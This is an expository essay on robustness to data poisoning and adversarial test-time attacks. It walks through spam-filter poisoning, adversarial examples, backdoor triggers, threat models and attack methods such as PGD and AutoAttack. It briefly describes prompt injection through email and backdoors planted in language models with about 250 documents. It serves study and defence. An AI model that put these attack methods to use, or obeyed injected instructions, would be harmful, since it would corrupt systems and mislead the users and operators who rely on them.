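# Robustness to data poisoning and test-time attacks as a criterion of trustworthy machine learning

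## Why accuracy on ordinary data is not enough

A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing rule by rule. Such models filter email, flag malicious files and read road signs, and they include the large language models behind chatbots. Developers usually judge a model by how often it gives the right answer on data like the data it learned from. This measure does not account for people who want the model to fail, such as a spammer who wants a message delivered or a malware author who wants a file to look harmless. They can tamper with the data a model learns from, which is data poisoning, or craft the inputs it receives once it is in use, which is a test-time attack. Many researchers and standards bodies now treat resistance to both as one of the properties a trustworthy system must have.

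### Training, testing and the score

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. A developer collects examples, each with a label giving the right answer, such as emails marked spam or legitimate for a spam filter. The developer sets some aside as a test set and gives the rest, the training set, to a training algorithm. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's answers fit the labels well. The developer then runs the model on the test set, which was not used in training. If the score is good enough, the developer assumes the model will do as well on other data of the same sort and deploys it.

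The score is normally clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. For a model $f$ and $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$,

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reliability extends the idea over time. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definition from an international standard: a reliable item keeps doing what its users require of it, and does not fail, over a stated period and in stated conditions. The conditions it has in mind are those of expected use, and it asks developers to measure accuracy on test sets that represent them.

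Both properties describe average behaviour on data nobody has tampered with. They carry over to future data only if those data follow the same distribution as the training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues call this assumption stationarity in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). It is reasonable for photographs of galaxies but false for spam, because spammers change their messages as soon as a filter starts to work.

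### Two attacks on a spam filter

A simple spam filter gives every word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. At test time, an attacker can keep the advertisement unchanged and add words with negative weights until the total falls below the threshold.

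Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how many words an attacker must add to a spam message to get it past a filter. They trained two kinds of filter on about 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their mail with random words. But an attacker with no access to the filter could choose better words by comparing word frequencies in public text, such as news articles, with those in an archive of spam. Adding fewer than 150 of these words to each message got half of the blocked spam through. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 30 words.

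Poisoning works earlier, on the training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. In their scenario an organisation retrains the filter regularly on the mail it receives. SpamBayes scores a word by taking the share of spam that contains it and dividing by that share plus the share of legitimate mail that contains it:

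$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H},$$

where $N_S$ and $N_H$ count the spam and legitimate messages and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ count those containing the word $w$. Take an invented case with 5,000 messages of each kind and a supplier's name that occurs in 20 legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. Now the attacker sends 101 spam emails that all contain the name. The share of spam containing it rises to about 2%, against 0.4% of legitimate mail, and the score jumps to 0.83. (SpamBayes also smooths these scores and combines those of the most telling words, which changes the figures but not the direction.)

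An attacker can make a spam filter treat nearly every English word as a sign of spam by putting a whole dictionary into each spam email the filter trains on. In experiments, 101 such emails, 1% of a training set of 10,000, made the filter so inaccurate that most users would gain nothing by keeping it. The 1% figure somewhat understates how much text the attacker added, because the emails are so long. With 204 of them, the attacker's words outnumbered those in the original mail about seven to one. An attacker can also target a particular email. For example, a contractor who wants the filter to block a rival's bid can send spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. When 300 such emails were added to a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30% of the words in the target email was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

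Attackers can also target other systems through their training data or their inputs. An adversarial example is an input, often a picture, that someone has altered, perhaps only slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. The padded spam message is one. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and poisoned training data can create one. Language models that read documents and web pages are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the model will read it, such as in an email that a user asks an assistant to summarise, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists prompt injection as a way to disrupt a system, corrupt its output, leak private data or misuse its abilities.

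### The case for a separate criterion

Accuracy on a test set of typical inputs doesn't show how a model will do when an attacker chooses the inputs it handles worst. Suppose a spam filter classifies 99% of 10,000 test messages correctly, and 40 of its 100 errors are spam that it lets through. A spammer who finds one message like those 40 can send it, unaltered, to a million people. The filter's accuracy on that campaign is zero, though its test accuracy is still 99%.

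When inputs can be altered, a network that is accurate on ordinary data can fail on almost all of them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained two small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks had error rates of 1.64% and 1.54% on fresh digits and made no errors on the training images. The team then searched for a small change to each training image that would flip the network's answer. An average change of about 0.06 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy from 100% to zero. Random changes were much less effective, as in the spam example, where random words did not help the spammer but chosen words did. Random noise of size 0.1, larger than the crafted change, caused no errors in either network. With noise ten times stronger, which left the digits hardly readable to a person, the networks were still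 right about half the time.

A larger digit classifier in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), trained without any defence, classified 99.2% of test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% under about the simplest attack available, which takes a single step of calculation and no search. The attack works out whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel in that direction by the same amount, here up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A shift of 0.3 is large enough to see, so this is a harsher test than the one Szegedy and colleagues ran.

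The figure that captures this is robust accuracy, which differs from clean accuracy by one symbol:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i].$$

$S(x_i)$ is the set of altered versions of $x_i$ that the attacker may use. Taking the minimum means that $x_i$ counts as a failure if the model gets any version in the set wrong. Clean accuracy can be near 1 while robust accuracy is near 0, so a buyer can infer very little about robust accuracy from clean accuracy.

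Training data often come from strangers. Collecting and labelling examples in a controlled setting is slow and expensive, so, as Cinà and colleagues note, developers download them from the internet or get them from outside vendors. Others start from a model trained by someone else, or pay a third party to do the training. Security tools are especially exposed because they learn from malicious samples supplied by adversaries. An attacker who can't break into a company's database can still submit a file to a public malware repository, from which the company may later collect training data.

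A poisoned model can pass every ordinary test. An attack that makes a spam filter block a rival's bid could go unnoticed, because the filter sorts nearly all other mail as before. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes would be noticed because it wrecks accuracy for everybody. Backdoor attacks are designed to leave ordinary accuracy intact. In an example that Cinà and colleagues repeat, an attacker adds a yellow sticker to a small share of the traffic signs in a training set and changes their labels. The trained classifier labels clean stop signs correctly but labels a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. If no test image has a yellow sticker, the test score doesn't measure how the classifier handles signs that do. If a developer collects poisoned data and splits them at random, some poisoned examples will also end up in the test set, where the model's wrong answer matches the wrong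 label and is scored as correct.

These attacks also happen outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, mostly to claim unemployment benefits. Researchers also examined 4,600 web pages on which a commercial phishing detector had been unsure and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking and blurring, without computing gradients. Real attacks may therefore be cruder than published ones, but that is only some comfort to defenders because the crude attacks also work.

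### How the idea entered the field

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) dates the first work on the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to an email would trick linear spam filters. Much of the literature on neural networks dates the subject to around 2014, after the digit experiments described above, but Biggio and Roli call that a misconception.

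In 2006, Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning can be secure, using a network intrusion detector as their running example. They classified attacks in three ways. An attacker either influences training (a causative attack) or only probes the finished model (an exploratory attack). The attacker aims either to get something past the system or to cause so many errors that people switch it off. The attacker also pursues either one particular target or any target available. The division between attacks on training and attacks on the finished model became standard, under the names poisoning and evasion. Barreno and colleagues described their own section on defences as speculative.

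In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a common type of classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can. They trained it on 100 examples to tell two digits apart, such as 7 from 1. Then they took one image of the class under attack, mislabelled it, and adjusted its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the retrained classifier's error. In the reported runs, adding that single image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling an image at random raised it much less. The attacker knew the whole training set, which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov concede is generally unrealistic, and they present the result as a worst case.

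*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, reposted in 2017) treats evasion as an optimisation problem. The classifier gives each file a score $g(x)$, positive for malicious, and the attacker looks for the version of a malicious file $x^0$ that minimises $g(x)$ while staying within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original. The attacker searches for this version by following the slope of $g$ downhill. An attacker who cannot see $g$ trains a substitute on similar data and attacks that. The method easily evaded detectors of malicious PDF files, even though a PDF attacker can only add content. The paper also argues explicitly for a separate security criterion, because the usual performance measures assume a stable source of data, which attackers are not, and so do not reliably assess security.

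Szegedy and colleagues independently found a similar method in the same year and gave adversarial examples their name. Their results drew more attention because they attacked deep neural networks, which had recently become the best systems for recognising images, and because the changes were nearly invisible. They could make a leading image classifier label randomly chosen pictures as ostriches. The field has since grown, and the NIST catalogue gives a count of more than 11,000 papers since 2021, as of July 2024. Theorists were still working on the 2013 finding in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). The question has also shifted slightly, from whether machine learning can be secure, as Barreno and colleagues asked, to whether it can be trustworthy, as Oprea, Singhal and Vassilev ask in the subtitle of *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning*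 (2022).

### Where NIST places resistance to attack

The Risk Management Framework names seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- valid and reliable: it does the job it is meant for, and goes on doing it
- safe: it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it resists attacks and recovers from shocks
- accountable and transparent: someone answers for it, and the people who deal with it can find out about it and its outputs
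- explainable and interpretable: users can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's control over their own data and identity
- fair: its makers look for harmful bias and manage it

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It lists adversarial examples and data poisoning under "secure and resilient", as common security concerns alongside the theft of models and training data.

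NIST's 2023 framework, which the agency is revising, puts "robustness" under "valid and reliable". Its definition, also taken from an international standard, is maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", such as fog on a camera lens or a different scanner at a hospital. This can confuse readers, because researchers who write about adversarial robustness mean something narrower and more demanding, which is maintaining performance under circumstances an opponent has chosen. The digit networks that withstood random noise but failed on every crafted image were robust only in the first sense, so a supplier's claim of "robustness" means little unless the supplier specifies which sense is meant.

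### The objection from ordinary security

One could object that these attacks are a security problem and have nothing to do with trusting the model. A system is not untrustworthy just because it needs locks, passwords and audits to keep hostile people out. This objection has good support. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) points out that Biggio and Roli's categories rest on the same triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability that security engineers apply to everything else. Ordinary controls also help. If only vetted staff can add training data, and the system logs who added what, it is harder for a stranger to poison the data.

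An auditor who examined SpamBayes after the attack would find that every component had worked to specification, yet the filter was useless. The attacker had only sent email, which anyone may do. The organisation had correctly labelled the attack emails as spam, and the algorithm had computed the scores its designers intended. The filter was vulnerable because it had learned to treat words common in spam as a sign of spam, and an attacker could make any word common in spam.

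*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concludes that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that decide the right label. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks to recognize digits and found that images crafted to fool the first also fooled the second 20% of the time, while images crafted against the second fooled the first 7% of the time. Stronger random noise fooled neither. Some crafted images also fooled networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. These rates are far from total, but they are hard to explain as coding errors or accidents of one training run.

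A programmer can find the faulty line behind a software bug, change it and ship a patch without altering the rest of the program. A learned weakness is spread across the weights, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights for vulnerabilities in the way they can often audit open-source code. Some remedies still help. Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining made their attack less effective, and Nelson and colleagues largely defeated the dictionary attack by excluding from training any email that made the filter noticeably worse. Both remedies change what the model learns, so neither is a local fix like a software patch.

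The objection has some merit where no outsider can reach either the training data or the inputs. For a model that predicts a boiler's temperature from the factory's own sensors, physical security may be the only protection worth paying for. NIST says that its characteristics of trustworthy AI rarely all apply in every setting. But a spam filter, a malware detector or an assistant that reads strangers' email can't be protected by keeping outsiders away, because it has to process hostile input.

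The NIST catalogue describes the study of these attacks as "neither a complete solution to, nor a subset of" any single characteristic of trustworthy AI. A system that resists every known attack can still be unfair or opaque. An attack can also damage almost any of these characteristics. The misread stop sign is a safety failure, and Cinà and colleagues describe poisoning designed to make a model less fair, or slower and more energy-intensive, without changing its accuracy.

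## Stating what the system must withstand

The 2017 paper whose undefended digit classifier fell to 6.4% accuracy also presented a classifier trained to withstand the same change of up to 0.3 in every pixel. A year later, nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, tested it under a different limit. The attacker could change the background by any amount but could not touch the digit or the pixels right next to it. The digits stayed legible, but the classifier got every image wrong. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, required no knowledge of the model and in half the cases produced an error within six tries.

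The same classifier is therefore robust or vulnerable depending on what the attacker may do. A claim of robustness has no definite meaning without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

### Writing a threat model

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker may want to make the whole system unusable, as the dictionary attack did to SpamBayes. The NIST catalogue calls this an availability breakdown. An integrity violation leaves the system working but makes it produce the output the attacker wants, on a few chosen inputs or, with a backdoor, on any input that contains the trigger. A privacy compromise extracts information about the training data or the model. For systems that generate text or images, the catalogue adds misuse, in which a user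 gets around the owner's restrictions on output.

The word "targeted" means different things for test-time attacks and for poisoning. A targeted test-time attack must produce one particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, while an untargeted one succeeds with any wrong answer. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few inputs the attacker chose in advance.

For models that classify or predict, the catalogue lists six capabilities:

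- training data control: adding or altering some of the training examples
- label limit: a restriction, under which the attacker supplies examples but someone else labels them
- testing data control: altering the inputs of the deployed model
- query access: submitting inputs and seeing the answers
- model control: altering the model's weights directly
- source code control: altering the training program or a library it uses

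An attacker of a language model can also have resource control, which is the ability to change a document or web page that the model will read while it works. Prompt injection through an email or a website depends on this ability.

This list helps a developer work out which attacks are possible. A backdoor, for instance, usually requires control of both training data and test inputs, because the attacker has to plant the trigger and later present it. The limit on labels matters for malware detectors because antivirus tools label the files that strangers submit. Poisoning without control of the labels, known as clean-label poisoning, typically takes more examples.

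Vassilev and colleagues illustrate training data control with attackers who sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to poison its spam filter, and with users who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours by talking to it. Both systems kept learning from whatever outsiders sent them.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, architecture and weights, to black-box, where the attacker knows little and can at most submit queries. Gray-box covers everything between, such as an attacker who knows the type of model but not its weights. Few outsiders have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to test how a system performs in the worst case and because confidential details can leak.

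### Robustness at test time

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its right label and $D$ for the set of changes the threat model allows. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,f(x+d)=y\ \text{ for every } d\in D\,\big].$$

This is the probability that the model classifies a randomly drawn input correctly whatever allowed change the attacker makes. The earlier formula estimates this probability from $n$ test inputs. The attacker may study the model before choosing $d$ and may choose a different $d$ for each input.

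No tester can try every $d$, so an algorithm searches for a harmful change. If the search fails, a harmful change may still exist. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high, but not too low, for the inputs tested. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network.

Robust accuracy is an average over inputs. If it is 60%, an attacker who receives a random input succeeds 40% of the time, but an attacker who can choose the starting input will choose one of the 40% on which the attack works.

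For images, researchers usually define $D$ as all changes up to some size $\epsilon$, and they measure size in one of two ways:

$$\|d\|_\infty=\max_j |d_j|,\qquad \|d\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j d_j^2}.$$

The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 size is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, so many small changes add up. (A third measure, L0, just counts how many numbers have changed.)

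A common L-infinity limit is 8/255. A digital picture stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. Under this limit, the attacker can change every number by up to 8, so 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. People rarely notice such a change. The digit classifier's limit of 0.3 allows a change of about 76.

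An L2 limit instead lets the attacker choose how to distribute the change across the picture. A 32 by 32 colour picture contains 3,072 numbers. With an L2 limit of 0.5, the attacker can move every number by about 2.3 steps, or a single number by 127. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8 steps gives an L2 size of about 1.74, well over the limit. A figure for robust accuracy is therefore incomplete without the limit's measure and size, and the brightness scale.

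Neither measure matches human perception very well. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change by either measure.

### Robustness to poisoning

For poisoning, the attacker changes the training set and the input $x$ stays as it is. Let $L$ be the training algorithm, so that $L(T)$ is the model trained on the set $T$, and let $\Delta(T)$ be all the training sets within the attacker's reach. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, call the prediction on $x$ robust if

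$$L(T')(x)=L(T)(x)\quad\text{for every } T'\in\Delta(T).$$

Drews and colleagues illustrate this with 13 points on a number line, each black or white. The training algorithm may make one cut, and it cuts at 10. Seven of the nine points at or below 10 are white, so the model labels the number 5 white. Suppose an attacker contributed up to two of the 13 points, and nobody knows which. Removing two points, one point or none gives 78 + 13 + 1 = 92 possible training sets. The cut at 10 remains a best choice in all of them, and at worst five of the seven remaining points on that side are white. The label for 5 therefore never changes, so it is robust to a poisoning budget of two. With 1,000 points and a budget of 10, there are about $10^{23}$ training sets, too many to try one by one, so Drews and colleagues looked for a certificate instead.

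Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, start from a version that requires the prediction to stay correct:

$$L(T')(x)=y\quad\text{for every } T' \text{ with } |T\oplus T'|\le\tau.$$

Here $|T\oplus T'|$ is the number of examples added plus the number removed, and $\tau$ is the budget. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion.

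A robustness requirement can be that predictions stay the same under attack or that they stay correct. A fraud detector that approves every payment meets the first requirement perfectly, because poisoning cannot make it approve any more fraud, but it fails the second on every fraudulent payment. The first requirement is weaker but still useful, because developers can check it on live inputs whose correct labels are not yet known. Correctness is the better requirement for comparing systems, and evaluators can report the share of test inputs that meet it alongside clean accuracy.

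Both formulas keep the test input fixed, so they don't cover the usual backdoor attack. Covering it requires $L(T')(x+d)=y$ for every reachable training set $T'$ and every trigger $d$ the attacker could add.

### Percentages, counts and dates

A poisoning budget can be a share of the training set or a number of examples, and the choice matters more as the dataset grows. One per cent is 100 emails in a 10,000-message inbox but ten million pages in a set of a billion web pages. A percentage suits an attacker who controls a fixed part of the supply, such as one of fifty hospitals that pool their records. A count better reflects the effort of an attacker who has to write and place each example, and researchers have planted backdoors in language models of quite different sizes with roughly the same number of documents, about 250.

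Most published poisoning attacks assume that the attacker can alter a large share of the training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the literature with a survey of 271 people who work with AI. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers from an earlier review, the attacks altered 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. Yet 30% of the respondents took no training data from public sources, and fewer than 11% took between 10% and 30% from them. The mismatch is slightly smaller than these figures suggest, because an attack that needs 10% of the data also threatens a company that takes 60% from the internet. But a single attacker is unlikely to control everything a company downloads.

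Wang and Feizi object to both kinds of budget. Someone who posts poisoned pages online can always post more, and one person can pose as many users, so a developer may have no basis for any fixed number. They propose limiting the attack's earliness and duration instead. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. If a company collects data until the end of June and an attacker is active in March and April, the earliness is four months and the duration is two. The attacker may add or remove any number of examples in that time but cannot backdate them. Ruling out backdating is reasonable where the company timestamps each record itself, but much less reasonable for web pages that carry their own dates.

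### Do real attackers look like this?

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the literature on defences and found well over fifty papers with nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it by at most $\epsilon$. They looked for a real system where an attacker would have to keep the change invisible, and found no compelling example. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers also want the stream to get past the filter. A spammer can write a message from scratch. A thief unlocking a stolen phone can show the camera anything. The literature's favourite example, the subtly altered stop sign, is also weak, since a vandal can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag without knowing any machine learning.

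The method of attack has drawn similar criticism. Most published attacks use gradients, which measure how each small change to the input would affect the model's error. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics, so security staff have given low priority to defences against gradient-based attacks. In slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues report searching a public database of AI incidents and finding none that involved gradients. They also complain that researchers ignore cost. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in dollars. Researchers usually count queries instead, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but submitted last, while the third-placed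 team used 608 and submitted first.

The survey by Grosse and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Outsiders could submit inputs to the model in 34.6% of cases, but could both submit inputs and inspect the model in only 4.1%. Most of the black-box attacks they compared needed 100 to 1,000 queries, and fewer than 5% of respondents set a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and another 16% set no limit. These figures are rough because the respondents volunteered through social media and professional groups and described their own systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors, because outsiders cannot see their gradients and their input features constrain one another.

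This evidence shows that gradient attacks are either rare or unrecorded, but not which. Apruzzese and colleagues raise the question in their title and answer it with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Gradients are also mainly a way to save effort. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best one at each step, which is much the same strategy as a gradient attack. If a gradient search finds thousands of failures close to ordinary inputs, a patient attacker may find some of them without gradients.

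A different defence of small-change limits is that they make robustness easier to measure. Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, explain that Goodfellow and two co-authors had intended the limit as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. If a change is too small to turn a cat into anything else, the right label is still "cat", so a computer can score millions of altered pictures without asking a person. If the attacker may submit any picture that looks natural, somebody has to decide what each one shows.

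The narrow limit is also a minimum requirement. If the real attacker can make every change in a set $D$, robust accuracy against that attacker cannot exceed robust accuracy against $D$. An image classifier that fails at 8/255 will therefore do no better against someone who can upload any image file. Passing at 8/255 is much weaker evidence about the real attacker than failing, as the repainted digits showed. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best solutions to the toy problem have not carried over to other threat models.

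The argument fails when real attackers cannot make the small changes. For example, a malware author cannot change every byte of a program by 3% and still have it run. For such systems, a small-change score is neither a minimum nor a maximum, and the developer has to work out the limit from what attackers can do.

### A threat model for a bank's fraud detector

A hypothetical bank handles 10 million card payments a month. Its fraud detector scores each payment on the amount, time and shop, and on aggregates such as the card's average spending over the past month. Every month the bank retrains the detector on the last six months of payments. It labels a payment as fraud if a customer disputed it or an investigator confirmed the fraud.

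| | Test-time attack | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Have a payment on a stolen card accepted | Make the detector trust one online shop that the gang runs |
| Stage | Deployment | Before each monthly retraining |
| Can change | Amount, time and shop | Which ordinary-looking payments enter the training data |
| Cannot change | The card's past spending | Dates, other customers' payments, the training code |
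| Knows | The features and the general type of model | The same, and the retraining schedule |
| Limit | At least €50 a payment, five attempts per card | 200 accounts, 12,000 payments, six months |
| Measure | Share of test frauds that the detector flags in every allowed version | Share of test frauds at the shop that it still flags after any poisoning within the limit |

The knowledge row follows published work on fraud. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which presents an attack on card-fraud detection, assumes that fraudsters know the model's general characteristics but not the aggregates, because they would have to reconstruct the card's history to get them. Stealing such details by deceiving staff is possible but hard on a large scale. *FRAUDability* (2023) similarly assumes an attacker who knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the training data or the weights, and who trains a substitute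 model on other data.

The table has no $\epsilon$ because a fraudster does not care whether a payment resembles an earlier one. Investigators see only the payments that the detector ranks as most suspicious, so *FRAUD-RLA* drops invisibility from the attacker's goals. Only fraudsters craft their payments, so the set of altered versions of a genuine payment contains only that payment.

The limit of five attempts affects how the bank should read its results. If 10% of the allowed versions of a fraud get through and the thief picks versions at random, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%. The measure in the table is stricter because it counts this fraud as a failure, which is right for a thief who has practised on a substitute model.

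The gang's 12,000 poisoning payments are 0.02% of the 60 million in the training set, but if its shop had only 3,000 other payments in those six months, the gang supplied 80% of the training data on that shop. The gang doesn't write the labels, but it can predict them, because nobody will dispute payments that its own members made. The bank dates every payment itself, so it is realistic to assume that the poisoning is limited in time.

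The gang could also plant a backdoor by making harmless payments of one odd amount, say €61.37, and later charging that exact amount to stolen cards. The gang controls both the training examples and the later payments, so the bank should test for this. An employee who can edit the training database is outside this threat model. The bank has to say so in writing and guard against that person by other means, such as access controls and logs.

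## Testing classifiers against altered inputs

A tester who has settled on a threat model can measure robust accuracy in a fixed order. For an image classifier, the steps are:

1. Write down the allowed changes, for example that every brightness value may move by at most 8/255.
2. Measure clean accuracy on the test set.
3. Run several strong attacks on every test image that the model gets right.
4. Report the share of all test images that the model still gets right after every attack.
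5. Study how the defence works, build an attack aimed at it in particular, and report the new figure if it is lower.

Step 4 counts an image as correct only if no attack fools the model on it. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on images 3 to 6. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but robust accuracy is 40%, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works. Steps 3 and 5 take most of the work, since any model looks robust under a weak attack.

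### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, which is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the right label. The attack starts at a random point within the limit and then repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1}=\text{Proj}\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big).$$

Each step is a smaller version of the one-step attack on the digit classifier: it moves every input number by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, which the sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives. "Proj" then pulls back any number that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. (The name is a little misleading, because the attack climbs the loss.)

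In an invented example, a classifier with two features computes the score $g(x)=3x_1-2x_2-0.5$ and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. It correctly labels the input (0.6, 0.4) positive, with a score of 0.5. For a positive input the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-g})$, and its gradient is $-(3,-2)/(1+e^{g})$. To increase the loss, the attacker follows the signs of the gradient, lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$. The attacker can change each feature by at most 0.15, with a step size of 0.1.

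| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Step 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Step 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.74 |
| Step 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.83 |

The classifier is wrong from step 2 onwards. Step 3 would have reached (0.40, 0.65), which is outside the limit, so the projection brings it back to (0.45, 0.55). No allowed change lowers the score further. The lowest score an attacker can force on a linear classifier is $g(x)-\epsilon(|w_1|+|w_2|)$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights, which here is $0.5-0.15\times5=-0.25$. This input would therefore be safe at any limit below 0.1. The sum runs over all features, so tiny changes to the 3,072 numbers in a small picture can add up to a wrong answer.

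In a neural network the gradient changes direction from point to point, so the attack needs many small steps and is not guaranteed to find the worst change. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that repeating the attack from new starting points can often cut measured accuracy by ten per cent or more.

### What AutoAttack adds

PGD has settings, and a tester who picks them badly gets a flattering score. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run in the same way on every model, with nothing to tune:

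- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps and halves them when the loss stops rising. Its loss is cross-entropy, the usual one for training classifiers.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search towards particular wrong classes. Its loss compares the scores of the right and wrong classes and divides by the spread among the top scores, so a model can't blunt the attack just by being very confident.
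- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps a change if the model's scores get worse.

The choice of attack can change which defence looks best. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, limiting the alterations to 8/255. All the models had adversarial training, and some also had an added module, either the older CIFS, which suppresses some of the network's internal signals, or the team's own A3, which rescales them.

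| Accuracy (%) | Unaltered | One step | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 85.04 | 56.96 | 49.12 | 47.51 | 44.28 |
| CIFS | 80.62 | 57.34 | 51.30 | 49.45 | 43.65 |
| A3 | 84.37 | 62.43 | 58.66 | 57.01 | 47.28 |

A3 seems to add 9.5 points of robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, but only 3 under AutoAttack. CIFS gains 2.2 points under PGD and loses 0.6 under AutoAttack. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowers these scores by less than two points, while AutoAttack lowers A3's score by nearly ten more. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a similar gap for another model, which scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

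AutoAttack takes a lot of computation, so some researchers shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three attacks and a quarter of the test images, which made its scores about half a point too high. The paper discloses this small error. A supplier's report should likewise state which attacks the tester ran and on how many images.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done their worst:

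$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d\in D} L\big(f_\theta(x+d),y\big)\Big].$$

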